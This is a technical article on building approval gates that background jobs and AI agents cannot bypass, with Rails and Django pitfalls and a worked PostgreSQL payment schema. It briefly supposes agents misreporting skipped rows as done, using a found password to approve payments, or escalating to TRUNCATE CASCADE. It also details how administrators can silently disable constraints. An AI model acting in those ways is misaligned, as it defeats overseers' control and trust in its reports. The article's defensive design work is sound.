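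Banks have a similar problem with transfers. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends a "final control gate" immediately before a transaction goes through. It mainly covers attackers, who might get a user to authorise one payment and then change its details before the bank sends it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts change between the check and the action that relies on it. A background job can have the same problem without an attacker, since hours or days of ordinary business may pass before it runs.

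The second design therefore repeats the check when the job acts. The job confirms that an approval exists for this exact record, that nobody has withdrawn it and that it hasn't expired. It also checks that the facts the approver relied on are still true. OWASP suggests cancelling an authorisation when the transaction data changes. Applying that to every field of a customer record would be too strict, because correcting the spelling of an address would cancel the approval. Someone has to choose which fields matter, such as the account's status for a deletion, or the amount and the recipient for a payment. OWASP also limits how long a user has to complete an authorisation. An approval waiting for a job needs a time limit too, though probably days instead of minutes.

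The job should check each record's approval in the same database transaction that deletes the record, with the record locked so that nobody can change it in between. Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes, and a job that checked approvals only at the start would miss one that someone withdrew five minutes later. Checking each record also lets people stop the remaining deletions in an emergency by withdrawing the approvals. This wouldn't have saved Atlassian's sites, because the engineers didn't know that the script was the cause until it had finished.

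When the check fails, the job should leave the record alone, report it and send it back for a new decision. This will delay some actions. A nightly payment run might skip a supplier whose bank details changed that afternoon, and the supplier may complain about the late payment. But the approver never saw the new details, and a fraudster could have changed them.

Both designs work only if whoever writes the job follows them. An old maintenance script may use neither, so the database must be able to reject its delete command.

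## Rules in application code compared with rules in the database

The term "data model" has two meanings. In a web application, it often means a set of classes, each of which is code that describes one kind of record, such as a payment, and what the program can do with it. To a database administrator, it means the schema, which defines the database's tables and columns and what they may contain. A developer told to "put the approval rule in the data model" could reasonably put it in either place, but a rule in a class works only when a program saves its changes through that class in the normal way.

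### How a nightly job bypasses a model class

Ruby on Rails is a framework for building web applications in the programming language Ruby. A Rails developer writes a model class for each database table, and the class can contain validations, which are conditions that Rails checks before saving a record. If a validation fails, Rails doesn't send the change to the database and gives the program a message to show the user, such as "Name can't be blank".

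A validation covers more than a dialog box does, because the admin screen, the API and most scripts save records through the same class. The Ruby on Rails guide to validations recommends this approach for most circumstances and says that end users can't bypass it. End users can't choose which Ruby method the server calls, but developers can, and the guide lists 19 methods that write to the database without running validations, as well as an option that turns them off for an ordinary save. It is hard to tell from the names which methods skip validations, since `update` runs them and `update_attribute` doesn't. `toggle!` flips a true-or-false column, so a single call could change `approved` from false to true without any check.

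Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a Rails application, and a separate program sends every payment with the status "released" to the bank. The company wants a person to approve each payment first, so a developer puts this rule in the class:

```ruby
class Payment < ApplicationRecord
  has_one :approval
  validates :approval, presence: true, if: -> { status == "released" }
end
```

When an employee tries to release an unapproved payment on the admin screen, the validation fails and the payment stays where it is. A few months later, another developer writes a nightly job to release the payments due that day:

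```ruby
Payment.where(status: "pending", due_on: Date.current)
       .update_all(status: "released")
```

The job releases every pending payment due that day, approved or not. It uses the `Payment` class, but according to the Ruby on Rails API reference, `update_all` sends a single UPDATE command straight to the database without running validations. The job reports no error, only the number of payments it changed.

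The second developer had a good reason to use `update_all`, because it sends the database one command instead of the at least 40,000 needed to save 40,000 payments one at a time. A reviewer would catch the problem only by knowing that the class contains an approval rule and remembering that this method skips it. An engineer at a database console, or an agent that writes its own database commands, doesn't use the class at all.

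If the rule had been in the schema, the database would have rejected the job's command. A single unapproved payment would have stopped the whole batch, because the command runs as one transaction. The developer would then have had to make the job select only approved payments.

### The same gap in Django

Django, a similar framework for Python, leaves a wider gap. Developers can put a model's rules in a method called `clean()`. Django's *Model instance reference* explains that forms run this method but that saving a record doesn't. Its example is a rule that a draft article may not have a publication date. The rule works for an article submitted through a form, but a script can set a date on a draft and save it. So a rule in `clean()` works much like a confirmation in the user interface, even though the code is in the model class.

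A developer can move the check into the `save()` method, as the reference does to stop anyone changing a record's creator. But Django's bulk `update()` doesn't call `save()`, so it skips the check. In *Link to discussion about Model.save() not being bulk-friendly from bulk_update() caveats*, Phung (2025) asked the project to explain the consequences better, because new contributors could choose the wrong method without realising what it would skip.

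In the forum thread *Make signals.pre_save work with queryset.update()*, a developer had written code to notify users whenever somebody verified a new product. It ran when an administrator verified one product and saved it, but not when a bulk action on the admin page set `is_verified` to true. Here the bulk action skipped only notifications, but it would have skipped a check on who may verify a product in the same way.

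A developer reported a bug to Django after changing a model's `delete()` method to mark a record as deleted and keep its data. Calling `delete()` on a group of records still removed them permanently. A maintainer closed the report as invalid because the documentation correctly says that bulk deletion doesn't call the model's own method. But the two methods have the same name, and the developer had changed the model's method to prevent permanent deletion.

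### Requests that arrive together

Even if every program runs the validations, two requests that arrive at the same time can break a rule. *Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis et al., 2015) examines this problem in open-source Rails applications. It calls application-level checks "feral" because developers use them in place of the database's own mechanisms for keeping data consistent. The sample was 67 projects with an average of 29 models each, according to the talk *What happens when you create a user in Rails*. Most of the consistency checks were in application code, and the projects rarely used transactions or locks. One exception was the online shop software Spree, which used a transaction when someone approved an order.

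A common example is the rule that no two users may share an email address. *The Perils of Uniqueness Validations* (Prior, 2013) explains that Rails first searches the table for the address, then inserts the new user if it finds nothing. Two requests can both search before either has inserted, and then both insert. Putting the search and the insertion in one transaction doesn't prevent this under the default settings of most databases. Bailis and colleagues easily created duplicates in their experiments. A uniqueness rule in the schema prevents them because the database checks for the address as part of the insertion.

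Many validations don't have this problem. For example, no other request can affect a check that a name isn't blank. According to The Morning Paper's *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), a summary of the study, 86.9% of the validations were safe when several requests added records at once. But only 36.6% were safe when requests could also delete records, because some rules require another record to exist, and another request may delete it between the check and the save.

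The payment rule is one of these, because a manager could withdraw the approval after Rails has found it but before Rails saves the payment as released. Background jobs have the same time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A foreign key, a schema rule that a row may refer only to a row that exists, would prevent this if each released payment had to refer to its approval. The database would then reject whichever came second, the withdrawal or the release.

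The percentages describe validations in the code, so they don't show how often real data went wrong. They also don't count skipped validations. Even a rule in the safe 86.9% does nothing when a program calls `update_all`. For an approval gate, the skipped check is probably the bigger danger, because the nightly job skips the rule every night, while a withdrawal causes trouble only if it arrives within a fraction of a second.

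### A single service for every status change

A company can also leave the rule in application code and make one service the only way to change a status. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open specification and accompanying software that take this approach for documents that AI agents rely on, such as a purchasing policy. The goal is to prevent cases like an agent approving a vendor under an outdated policy. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published ones. A reviewer has to approve each version before it is published, and reviewers may not approve versions they wrote.

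The software enforces this rule in the API code that changes the document's status, not in the user interface, so a screen with a missing check can't publish a document by mistake.

For a service like this to be enough, several things must be true, and ContextNest doesn't guarantee all of them:

- **The rule is switched on.** By default, ContextNest approves new documents as soon as someone creates them. Changing this takes one line in a configuration file, so anyone who can edit that file can also turn approval off.
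- **Nothing else can write the status.** ContextNest keeps each document as a text file with its status in the header. Anyone with write access to the folder can open a draft in a text editor and change "draft" to "published".
- **The author and the reviewer are different people.** ContextNest typically identifies people by email address and records one author for each version. A colleague who wrote half the text could approve it.

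ContextNest keeps a chain of hashes, short codes computed from each version's content, author and date, so that a later check can detect an altered version. But an agent may have acted on the document before that check, and Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access could change the hashes as well as the content. They have planned an experiment on detecting tampering, but their published results concern how well agents find the right documents.

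The company with the supplier payments could meet the second condition by using database permissions to let only the payment service's account change the status column. The nightly job, the scripts and any agents would use accounts that can't. The job would then have to call the service to release each payment, and the approval rule could stay in Ruby. This works well if the service is small. But if the service is the whole Rails application, code anywhere in it can still use `update_all` to change the column, and the company would again rely on reviewers to notice calls that skip the rule.

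### A database policy for agents

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) argues that the database should enforce rules on what agents do with data. Developers used to write data validation and access control into each application, and databases later took over much of that work. Summers and colleagues want the same for rules about how data may flow and change. They doubt that better models will ever eliminate serious errors and expect people to tire of checking every action. A rule in the database would apply to any agent, whoever built it.

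In one example of how the FlowGuard system works, a user account starts as "Created" and should become "Verified" after the user confirms an email address. An agent that updates statuses might make a change that the process doesn't allow, even if it has instructions not to. To prevent this, an administrator writes a policy that the old status must be "Created" and the new one "Verified". FlowGuard adds that condition to each update command, and the database leaves any row that fails it unchanged. If an agent tries to verify 1,000 users and ten of them are "Suspended", the other 990 become verified.

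Skipping the ten rows is convenient, but the agent might report that it had verified everyone. Instead, FlowGuard can cancel the whole query, as it does in an example about school statistics. For payments, cancelling seems better unless the system reports every skipped row to somebody.

This policy checks the order of the statuses but not whether anyone confirmed the address, so it isn't yet an approval gate. An agent could mark every "Created" user as "Verified" without breaking it. FlowGuard's policies can refer to other tables, so an administrator could probably add a condition that an approval record exists. A harder limitation is that FlowGuard handles only processes that never return to an earlier status. Approvals often return to one, for example when a manager sends a payment back for correction and the employee resubmits it. For future work, Summers and colleagues suggest holding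 the rows that break a policy until a person has checked them, which would be much closer to an approval gate.

FlowGuard performed well in early tests. Summers and colleagues ran part of a standard set of database queries with a policy that removed any result drawn from fewer than 1,500 rows. FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries, and some ran faster than without a policy because the database had fewer results to handle. Two alternative systems, which first record where each result came from and then apply the policy, added at least ten times as much overhead. But the test only used queries that read data, so it doesn't measure how much time the status policy would add. It would probably add little, because the database only has to compare the old and new versions of each row. How to manage thousands of policies at once is still unsolved.

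### The case against database rules

The usual way to enforce a status rule in a database is a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. Summers and colleagues consider triggers too heavyweight for this purpose and hard to reason about. Someone reading the nightly job sees one UPDATE command and no sign that it runs other code. If that code changes a second table with its own trigger, the effects become difficult to follow. This is a good reason to keep triggers out of most business logic, but it applies less to an approval rule that only rejects changes, because the worst unexpected effect is an error message.

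Database rules also split an application's logic between its code and its database. According to the Rails guide, these rules tie an application to one kind of database and can make testing and maintenance harder. *Managing data constraints in database-backed web applications* (2020), a study of Rails applications, found that developers struggle to keep rules consistent across components. If a company starts requiring two approvals for large payments, its developers may update the Ruby class and forget the database trigger.

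If the application and the database enforce different versions of a rule, the mismatch is more dangerous when the database is less strict, because the nightly job can then release a payment with one approval when it needs two. When the application is less strict, a user gets an unexpected error and the payment waits. So when the company tightens the rule, it should change the database first.

Errors from database rules are harder to present to users. Rails attaches a failed validation to the field that caused it, so the page can show the message next to that field. A database sends the application an error, often with a technical name for the rule, and a developer has to turn it into a message the user can act on. *What happens when you create a user in Rails* gives this as a reason frameworks prefer their own checks, because error handling grows with the number of database rules.

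The two kinds of check can work together. thoughtbot's *validation database constraint or both* advises developers to use a schema rule whenever they need to keep bad data out of the database, and describes validations as a user interface for errors. It doesn't recommend duplicating every rule. In the payment application, the validation would show an employee the message "This payment needs an approval", and the database would stop the nightly job. The company could leave its rules about phone numbers and postcodes in Ruby, because mistakes in that data are easy to correct later.

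## Building a payment gate in PostgreSQL

The nightly job in the Rails application could release unapproved payments because it skipped the checks in the class that contained the approval rule. The example below puts the rule in the schema of a PostgreSQL database. An AI agent may propose a payment, but nobody can release one without a person's approval.

This invented example follows a single payment of £1,840 to Norwood Paper, a stationery supplier. The agent proposes the payment, a manager named Dana approves it through an approval service, and a program called the payment worker sends it to the bank. The commands are in SQL, the language programs use to instruct a database.

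### The payments table

```sql
CREATE TABLE payments (
  payment_id   bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  payee        text NOT NULL,
  amount       numeric(12,2) NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
  requested_by text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  status       text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'proposed'
               CHECK (status IN ('proposed', 'released', 'sent')),
  approval_id  bigint,
  UNIQUE (payment_id, requested_by)
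);
```

The database numbers each payment, and this one gets number 52. It starts as "proposed", becomes "released" when a manager approves it and becomes "sent" when the worker submits it to the bank.

The `payee` column holds Norwood Paper's bank account number, 41920376, so that nobody can redirect the money after Dana's approval by editing another table. A tidier design would store a supplier number and keep the account numbers in a separate suppliers table, but an edit to that table could then redirect the money without changing the approved payment.

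`requested_by` defaults to `session_user`, the name the program used to log in to the database. The `approval_id` column is null, meaning empty, until a manager approves the payment. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, a check passes if its result is true or null. A payment with a null status would therefore pass the check for the three permitted states, so the status column also needs `NOT NULL`.

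### The approvals table

```sql
CREATE TABLE approvals (
  approval_id  bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  payment_id   bigint NOT NULL,
  payee        text NOT NULL,
  amount       numeric(12,2) NOT NULL,
  requested_by text NOT NULL,
  approved_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  approved_at  timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  expires_at   timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now() + interval '3 days',
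  CHECK (approved_by <> requested_by),
  FOREIGN KEY (payment_id, requested_by)
    REFERENCES payments (payment_id, requested_by),
  UNIQUE (approval_id, payment_id, payee, amount)
);
```

Each row is an approval record. It repeats the payee and the amount because Dana approves a payment of £1,840 to account 41920376, and her approval does not cover later changes to payment 52.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides on agents, makes the same point with a different mechanism: an approval should cover one exact effect, never a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone". The program writes out the intended action in full and stores a hash of it in the approval. It refuses to act if the action no longer produces the same hash. For a payment, two ordinary columns are enough, and a person can read them. A hash is better for larger content. For example, the slides ask students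 to consider publishing grades for 120 people when one score changes after the approval. A single column with a hash of the score file would catch the change, while a column for every score would be impractical.

`CHECK (approved_by <> requested_by)` stops people from approving their own requests. A check can only use values from its own row, so the approval must include a copy of the requester's name. The foreign key below the check ensures that the copy is correct. If Dana had requested payment 52 and the approval named someone else as the requester, no payment would match that number and name, so the database would reject the row.

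The check compares logins, though, and one person can use two of them. If Dana tells the agent to propose a payment, the requester is `payment_agent`, so Dana can approve it. A person has still approved the payment, as the gate requires, but a company that wants two people involved also has to record who instructed the agent.

### Tying the release to the approval

So far nothing stops a payment from becoming "released" with no approval. Two more rules do that:

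```sql
ALTER TABLE payments
  ADD CONSTRAINT release_needs_approval
    CHECK (status = 'proposed' OR approval_id IS NOT NULL),
  ADD CONSTRAINT approval_matches_payment
    FOREIGN KEY (approval_id, payment_id, payee, amount)
    REFERENCES approvals (approval_id, payment_id, payee, amount);
```

The first rule requires a released or sent payment to have an approval number, but on its own it would accept any number. The second rule is a composite foreign key, which compares several columns at once. It requires an approval with that number to exist for the same payment, payee and amount.

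The last line of the approvals table is needed because PostgreSQL only allows a foreign key to reference columns that are declared unique together. The line adds no new restriction, since the approval number is already unique.

When Dana clicks "approve", the approval service runs this transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO approvals (payment_id, payee, amount, requested_by)
  VALUES (52, '41920376', 1840.00, 'payment_agent')
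  RETURNING approval_id;                        -- returns 9
UPDATE payments SET status = 'released', approval_id = 9
  WHERE payment_id = 52 AND status = 'proposed';
COMMIT;
```

If the agent later tries to change the account number, or the amount to £18,400, no approval matches the new row and the database rejects the change. To correct a released payment, someone has to return it to "proposed" and get a new approval.

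The agent might also change the amount while Dana is still reading. Dana's screen shows £1,840, but the payment is now for £18,400 when Dana clicks. The service writes an approval for £1,840, the second command fails because the amounts differ, and the transaction rolls back, so neither change is saved. This check only works if the service writes the figures it showed to Dana. A programmer could easily have it copy the current amount from the payments table when Dana clicks, which would take less code but would approve £18,400.

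The foreign key should also keep its default update behaviour, which blocks changes to an approved amount that a payment depends on. The `ON UPDATE CASCADE` option would instead copy the new amount to the payment, so raising the amount in approval 9 would also raise the amount of payment 52.

#### Nulls in the composite key

A proposed payment has a payee and an amount but no approval, so one of the foreign key's four columns is null. By default, PostgreSQL skips the foreign key check if any of those columns is null, so the key doesn't block the proposal. The stricter setting, `MATCH FULL`, rejects a mixture of null and non-null values, so it would reject every new proposal.

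The default is dangerous if any column in the foreign key other than `approval_id` can be null. If a developer adds the invoice number to the key and some payments have no invoice, PostgreSQL skips the whole foreign key check for those payments, including the amount. The agent could then change an approved £1,840 to £18,400. Every column in the key except `approval_id` therefore has to be `NOT NULL`, and `release_needs_approval` covers payments where `approval_id` is null.

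### Why one check is not enough

A PostgreSQL check constraint can't contain a query and can only use the columns of the current row. A single check on the payments table therefore can't enforce the rule that a released payment must have an unexpired approval.

A check that calls a function to look up the approval won't catch a later deletion of that approval. PostgreSQL runs a check only when someone adds or changes the row it belongs to, and deleting an approval changes nothing in the payments table. PostgreSQL still accepts such a check, and simple tests will probably pass. A foreign key verifies that the approval exists when someone adds or changes a payment, and it also stops the deletion of an approval that a payment refers to.

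The hidden query can also make a backup impossible to restore. Avrot's *Constraint documentation* describes a database where a check used a function to compare two tables. The backup program saved the tables in an order that made the check fail during the restore. Foreign keys don't have this problem because PostgreSQL's own backup program adds them only after it has loaded the data.

Expiry is difficult for the same reason. An approval expires without any row changing. `CHECK (expires_at > now())` would pass when Dana approves the payment, but PostgreSQL would not evaluate it again unless someone edited the row or restored a backup. The restore would then fail, because most of the old approvals would have expired. The worker therefore has to check the time limit just before it sends the payment.

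In UT Austin's slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes. A worker that runs nightly needs a longer limit, and three days lets a payment approved on Friday evening go out on Monday.

A trigger can read other tables and the current time, so it could check the time limit at release. But approval and release happen together here, and the delay that matters comes afterwards.

### Using an approval once

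Because the payment number is part of the key, two payments can't share an approval. If the agent proposes paying the same invoice again as payment 53, approval 9 doesn't match it, even though the payee and the amount are the same.

The same payment could still go out twice. Someone repairing data might change payment 52 from "sent" back to "released", and approval 9 would still match. A third table prevents this:

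```sql
CREATE TABLE spent_approvals (
  approval_id bigint PRIMARY KEY REFERENCES approvals,
  spent_by    text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  spent_at    timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);
```

The worker must add a row to this table before it sends a payment. The table's primary key can't contain the same value twice, so a second attempt to use approval 9 fails, whatever the payment's status. UT Austin's slides describe another way to prevent reuse, in which the approval contains a random number that the program marks as used.

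The table also handles withdrawals. If Dana withdraws approval 9, the service returns the payment to "proposed", clears its approval number and adds 9 to `spent_approvals` in one transaction. Nobody can then reattach approval 9 to get the payment sent. If the worker has already used the approval, the service's row is a duplicate, so the withdrawal fails and the service can tell Dana that it's too late.

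### Separate roles

The rules above apply to any ordinary program that writes to the tables, but a program that could write its own approvals would satisfy all of them. Each PostgreSQL role, which is an account or a group of accounts, therefore gets only the permissions its work requires.

```sql
CREATE ROLE payment_agent  LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE payment_worker LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE approver NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE dana LOGIN IN ROLE approver;

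GRANT SELECT ON payments TO payment_agent;
GRANT INSERT (payee, amount) ON payments TO payment_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (payee, amount) ON payments TO payment_agent;

GRANT SELECT ON payments, approvals TO approver;
GRANT UPDATE (status, approval_id) ON payments TO approver;
GRANT INSERT (payment_id, payee, amount, requested_by)
  ON approvals TO approver;
GRANT INSERT (approval_id) ON spent_approvals
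  TO approver, payment_worker;
```

A fifth role, `payment_owner`, owns the tables. No program uses it in daily work.

Each role can fill in only the columns listed in brackets. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter in the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the other columns get their default values. The approver role can't write to `approved_by`, so the database fills in the login. The role can't write to `expires_at` either, so nobody can grant themselves an approval that lasts a year. In the same way, the agent can't claim that somebody else requested a payment.

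If the agent already has permission to update the whole payments table, revoking its permission on the `status` column has no effect. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT* documentation, the table permission still covers every column. The administrator has to revoke the table permission and then grant update permission on the two columns.

Nobody who can approve payments should also be able to change payees or amounts. Otherwise, Dana could change the account number on a payment the agent had requested and then approve it. The requester would still be `payment_agent`, so the self-approval check would pass. If managers also propose payments, they should get permission to add new ones but not to edit existing ones.

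#### Whose login it is

The `approved_by` column records only which database login wrote the row. For the value `dana` to show that Dana approved the payment, the approval service must connect as `dana` only after Dana has logged in, and no other program may be able to connect as `dana`. If Dana keeps the database password in a file on a laptop and runs a coding agent there, the agent can approve payments as Dana.

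Most web applications connect to the database through one shared account, so `session_user` is the same for every approval. The service has to write Dana's name, and the database has to accept it unverified. That may be acceptable if the service is small and does nothing else. `SYSTEM_USER` offers a compromise. Paquier explains in *pgsql* that it reports how somebody authenticated and under what identity. Managers could therefore share one database role and still be recorded under their own names, as long as each of them authenticates to the database separately. The requester's name would need the same format, or the check would treat values like "gss:dana" and "dana" as different people.

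Some teams prefer to put the two commands that approve a payment in a function and give managers permission to run only that. The function can run with its owner's permissions, so managers need no direct access to the tables. The agent could also call the function, because every role in the database can run a new function unless the developer revokes that permission. While a function runs with its owner's permissions, `current_user` is the owner, so it would record the wrong approver. The original login stays in `session_user`, which only a superuser (an administrator with unlimited rights) can change.

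### The payment worker

Only the worker program has the key to the bank's API. If other programs had it too, an agent that found the key could pay anybody without touching the database.

The worker doesn't read the payments table directly. It reads a view, which is a stored query that programs can use like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW payments_to_send AS
  SELECT p.payment_id, p.payee, p.amount, p.status, p.approval_id
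  FROM payments p
  WHERE p.status = 'released'
    AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM approvals a
                WHERE a.approval_id = p.approval_id
                  AND a.expires_at > now());

GRANT SELECT ON payments_to_send TO payment_worker;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON payments_to_send TO payment_worker;
```

Proposed payments and payments with expired approvals don't appear in the view, so the worker's code doesn't need to exclude them. The worker can change a payment's status only while the payment is in the view. After the worker marks payment 52 as sent, the payment leaves the view, and the worker can't change the status back.

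PostgreSQL's row security could do something similar. An administrator writes a policy that decides which rows a role can see or change. The policy would have to show the worker both released and sent payments. If it showed only released payments, the worker's attempt to mark one as sent would fail with an error, because the changed row would no longer be visible to the worker. Superusers, and normally table owners, can bypass these policies.

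#### The locked transaction

For each payment in the view, the worker runs this transaction before it contacts the bank:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT approval_id, payee, amount FROM payments_to_send
  WHERE payment_id = 52 FOR UPDATE;             -- returns approval 9
INSERT INTO spent_approvals (approval_id) VALUES (9);
UPDATE payments_to_send SET status = 'sent' WHERE payment_id = 52;
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the payment until the transaction ends, so anyone else who tries to change it has to wait. Without the lock, somebody could return the payment to "proposed" just after the worker had read it. The worker's update would then match no rows, which isn't an error in PostgreSQL, so the worker would go on to pay £1,840 unless its code checked how many rows had changed. With the lock, the worker either gets a row that nobody else can change until it finishes, or gets no row and stops.

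The approval service doesn't need an explicit lock, because the foreign key compares the amounts when the service releases the payment. A rule about several payments would need one. Suppose the company allows at most £10,000 a day, the day's total is £9,000, and two managers each approve a £1,000 payment at the same moment. Both transactions read £9,000 and allow the payment, so the total reaches £11,000. Locking the payments wouldn't help, because they are different rows. Both transactions would have to lock the same row first, such as one that holds the day's total, so that the second reads the total after the first has changed it.

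#### The bank cannot roll back

The worker calls the bank only after `COMMIT`. If it called the bank earlier and crashed before committing, PostgreSQL would roll back the transaction but couldn't undo the bank transfer.

If the worker paid first and recorded the payment afterwards, a crash in between would leave payment 52 as "released" with its approval unused, and the worker would pay Norwood Paper again after restarting. If the worker records the payment first, as above, a crash can leave it marked as "sent" when the bank never received it. That is also a mistake, but the company still has the money and the supplier will complain. "Sent" therefore means that the worker has claimed the payment and will not claim it again.

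Somebody still has to compare the payments marked as sent with the bank statement and get a new approval for any that are missing. If the bank can reject duplicates, the worker should also include the payment number in its request. The database can't guarantee more than this for an action in another company's system. Approval ledgers for outside services are meant to provide the missing guarantees.

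### When the action is a deletion

A company that wants the same protection for its customer records can't reuse the payment rules directly. Those rules check the row that a command leaves behind, and deleting a customer leaves no row to check for a reference to an approval.

A view can limit what the deletion job may delete:

```sql
CREATE VIEW customers_to_delete AS
  SELECT c.* FROM customers c
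  WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM deletion_approvals d
                WHERE d.customer_id = c.customer_id
                  AND d.expires_at > now());

GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON customers_to_delete TO deletion_worker;
```

The job can delete customers through the view, which contains only approved ones. This is weaker than the payment gate, whose constraints stop even an old script with permission to update payments from releasing an unapproved one. A script with permission to delete from the customers table directly bypasses the view, so the administrator has to find every role with that permission and revoke it.

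A foreign key can partly protect against the scripts that remain. The company could keep a table of holds, with one row for each customer that refers to the customer's record. By default, PostgreSQL does not allow anyone to delete a row that another row refers to, so nobody could delete a customer until the hold was removed, and only the approval service would have permission to remove it. A customer added without a hold would have no protection, so the system has to create both together.

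`DELETE` is only one of the commands that can destroy the data. PostgreSQL treats three of them as separate powers:

| Command | What it removes | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` | The rows that the command selects | Roles with `DELETE` permission |
| `TRUNCATE` | Every row in the table | Roles with `TRUNCATE` permission |
| `DROP TABLE` | The table itself | The table's owner and superusers |

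A common way to guard deletions is a trigger that runs whenever someone deletes a row, but the PostgreSQL manual page *TRUNCATE* says that emptying a whole table with that command doesn't run those triggers. Guarding against `TRUNCATE` requires a separate trigger or, better, giving nobody permission to use it.

The holds table would give the customers table a little protection from `TRUNCATE`, because PostgreSQL won't truncate a table that other tables reference through foreign keys unless the same command includes those tables. Adding `CASCADE` includes them automatically, and the command then empties the customers table, the holds table and any other table that references either of them. An agent that gets an error from the plain command may well try `CASCADE` next. It would need the `TRUNCATE` permission on all of those tables, which is a good reason never to grant it.

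The right to drop a table comes with ownership and can't be granted or revoked separately. The role that creates a table normally becomes its owner. Web frameworks create and alter tables through scripts called migrations, and small companies often run these with the same login that the application uses. The application then owns its tables, and an agent with that login can drop the customers table or remove the constraints from the payments table, despite the permissions above. Migrations should run under a separate login that neither the application nor any agent has.

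### What administrators can still do

Database administrators can bypass every rule in this example. Some of them need that ability to repair data when something has gone wrong. There are several ways to do it, and some are hard to notice afterwards.

A table's owner can drop the composite foreign key, change an approved amount and add the key back. End Point Dev's *Postgres system triggers error* (2012) suggests dropping and re-adding a foreign key as a workaround for owners who aren't allowed to switch off its checks. Adding the key back makes PostgreSQL check every row again, so it would find a payment whose amount no longer matched, but not one whose account number the owner had changed before the worker paid and restored afterwards.

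**Leaving the rule in place but inactive.** PostgreSQL can also mark a rule as `NOT ENFORCED`, which keeps it in the schema but stops the database from checking it. Since version 19, released in November, an owner can do this to an existing check, as was already possible for a foreign key (PostgreSQL, 2026). In that version, one command each would disable `release_needs_approval` and `approval_matches_payment`. Both names would still appear in the schema, so an audit also has to check whether the rules are enforced.

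PostgreSQL enforces foreign keys with internal triggers, which a superuser can disable. dbi services' *Enabling, disabling, and validating foreign key constraints in PostgreSQL* describes a test in which the database still listed the foreign key as valid after its triggers were disabled. Enabling them again didn't make PostgreSQL check the existing rows. A superuser could therefore disable the triggers, release a payment with a made-up approval number and enable them again, and the schema would look as it did before. To find such a payment, an auditor would have to compare the two tables or drop and recreate the foreign key.

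The `session_replication_role` setting has a similar effect for a single connection, without locking the table. It exists for copying data between databases. Checks still work under it because they aren't triggers, so a released payment would need an approval number, but the number wouldn't have to belong to a real approval.

Superusers ignore permissions, so they can write to any column of the approvals table, including `approved_by`. They can also change `session_user` and approve a payment under Dana's name. Even without superuser access, an administrator who controls the approver role could run `GRANT approver TO payment_agent`, which would let the agent approve every payment request except its own.

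Administrators can also break the gate by accident. Suppose a developer writes a migration to store amounts in pence, replacing `amount` with a new column. When PostgreSQL drops the old column, it also drops the foreign key that used it, without reporting an error. Payments continue to work, and a released payment still has to reference an approval, but that approval could now be for any payment and any amount. Tests that try to release a payment with a mismatched approval would catch this if the company runs them after each migration.

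Restoring a backup can cause a more expensive accident, a duplicate payment. Suppose Dana approves payment 52 on Monday afternoon, the company takes a backup that evening and the worker sends the payment at two o'clock on Tuesday morning. On Wednesday a disk fails and an administrator restores Monday's backup. The payment is "released" again, and its row in `spent_approvals` is gone because the worker wrote it after the backup. The approval is valid until Thursday, so the worker will send Norwood Paper another £1,840. The database can't detect the error because its data is consistent. After a restore, the administrator should keep the worker switched off until someone has compared the released payments with the bank's records.

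The company can at least limit how often anyone uses the `payment_owner` and superuser logins. UT Austin's slides recommend requiring either two people or a "break-glass" procedure for irreversible or destructive actions. A break-glass procedure is an emergency route with stronger proof of identity, extra logging and a review afterwards. Here, both logins could stay locked away until an engineer gives a reason to use them. The log has to go to a system the engineer can't edit, because a superuser can change anything stored in the database, including a record of what they did.

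## Testing the payment gate

The payment gate exists to keep one statement true: every released or sent payment has a matching approval by someone other than its requester. Programmers call a statement that must always hold an invariant. This query looks for payments that break it, so it must return no rows:

```sql
SELECT p.payment_id, p.status, p.approval_id
FROM payments p
WHERE p.status IS DISTINCT FROM 'proposed'
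  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approvals a
    WHERE a.approval_id = p.approval_id
      AND a.payment_id  = p.payment_id
      AND a.payee       = p.payee
      AND a.amount      = p.amount
      AND a.approved_by <> p.requested_by);
```

The query repeats most of what the constraints enforce, because it has to work even if someone has removed them. `IS DISTINCT FROM` finds a payment with a null status, which `<>` would skip. The last line takes the requester's name from the payment, not from the copy in the approval. The query ignores expiry because a payment properly sent last month has an expired approval by now.

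pgTAP, a framework for writing PostgreSQL tests in SQL, has a function called `is_empty()` that fails if a query returns any rows and prints the ones it found. Every test below can end with it.

### Trying every entry point

The first job is to list every way into the payments table and try a forbidden release through each. Suppose payment 53 is proposed and nobody has approved it:

| Entry point | Login | What to try | What should happen |
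|---|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | `dana` | Release 53 with no approval, then with approval 9 | The check rejects one and the foreign key the other |
| API for proposals | `payment_agent` | Send a new payment with the status "released" | Permission error, or the API ignores the status |
| Command line | Each login in turn | Type the `UPDATE` by hand | An error |
| Scheduled job | `payment_worker` | Mark 53 as sent through the view | No error, and no row changes |
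| Invoice import | `payment_agent` | Load a file with a status column | Permission error |
| Migration | `payment_owner` | Release 53 as part of a data repair | The check rejects it |
| Agent tool | `payment_agent` | Have the tool run the `UPDATE` | Permission error |

The list should come from the database's logins and connection logs as well as from people's memories, because people forget old scripts.

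When the scheduled job tries to update payment 53, the update changes nothing and raises no error, because the payment isn't in the worker's view. A test therefore can't rely on an error alone and has to look at the payment afterwards. The migration can pass its test and still drop the check on the next line, which is another reason to rerun the tests after every migration.

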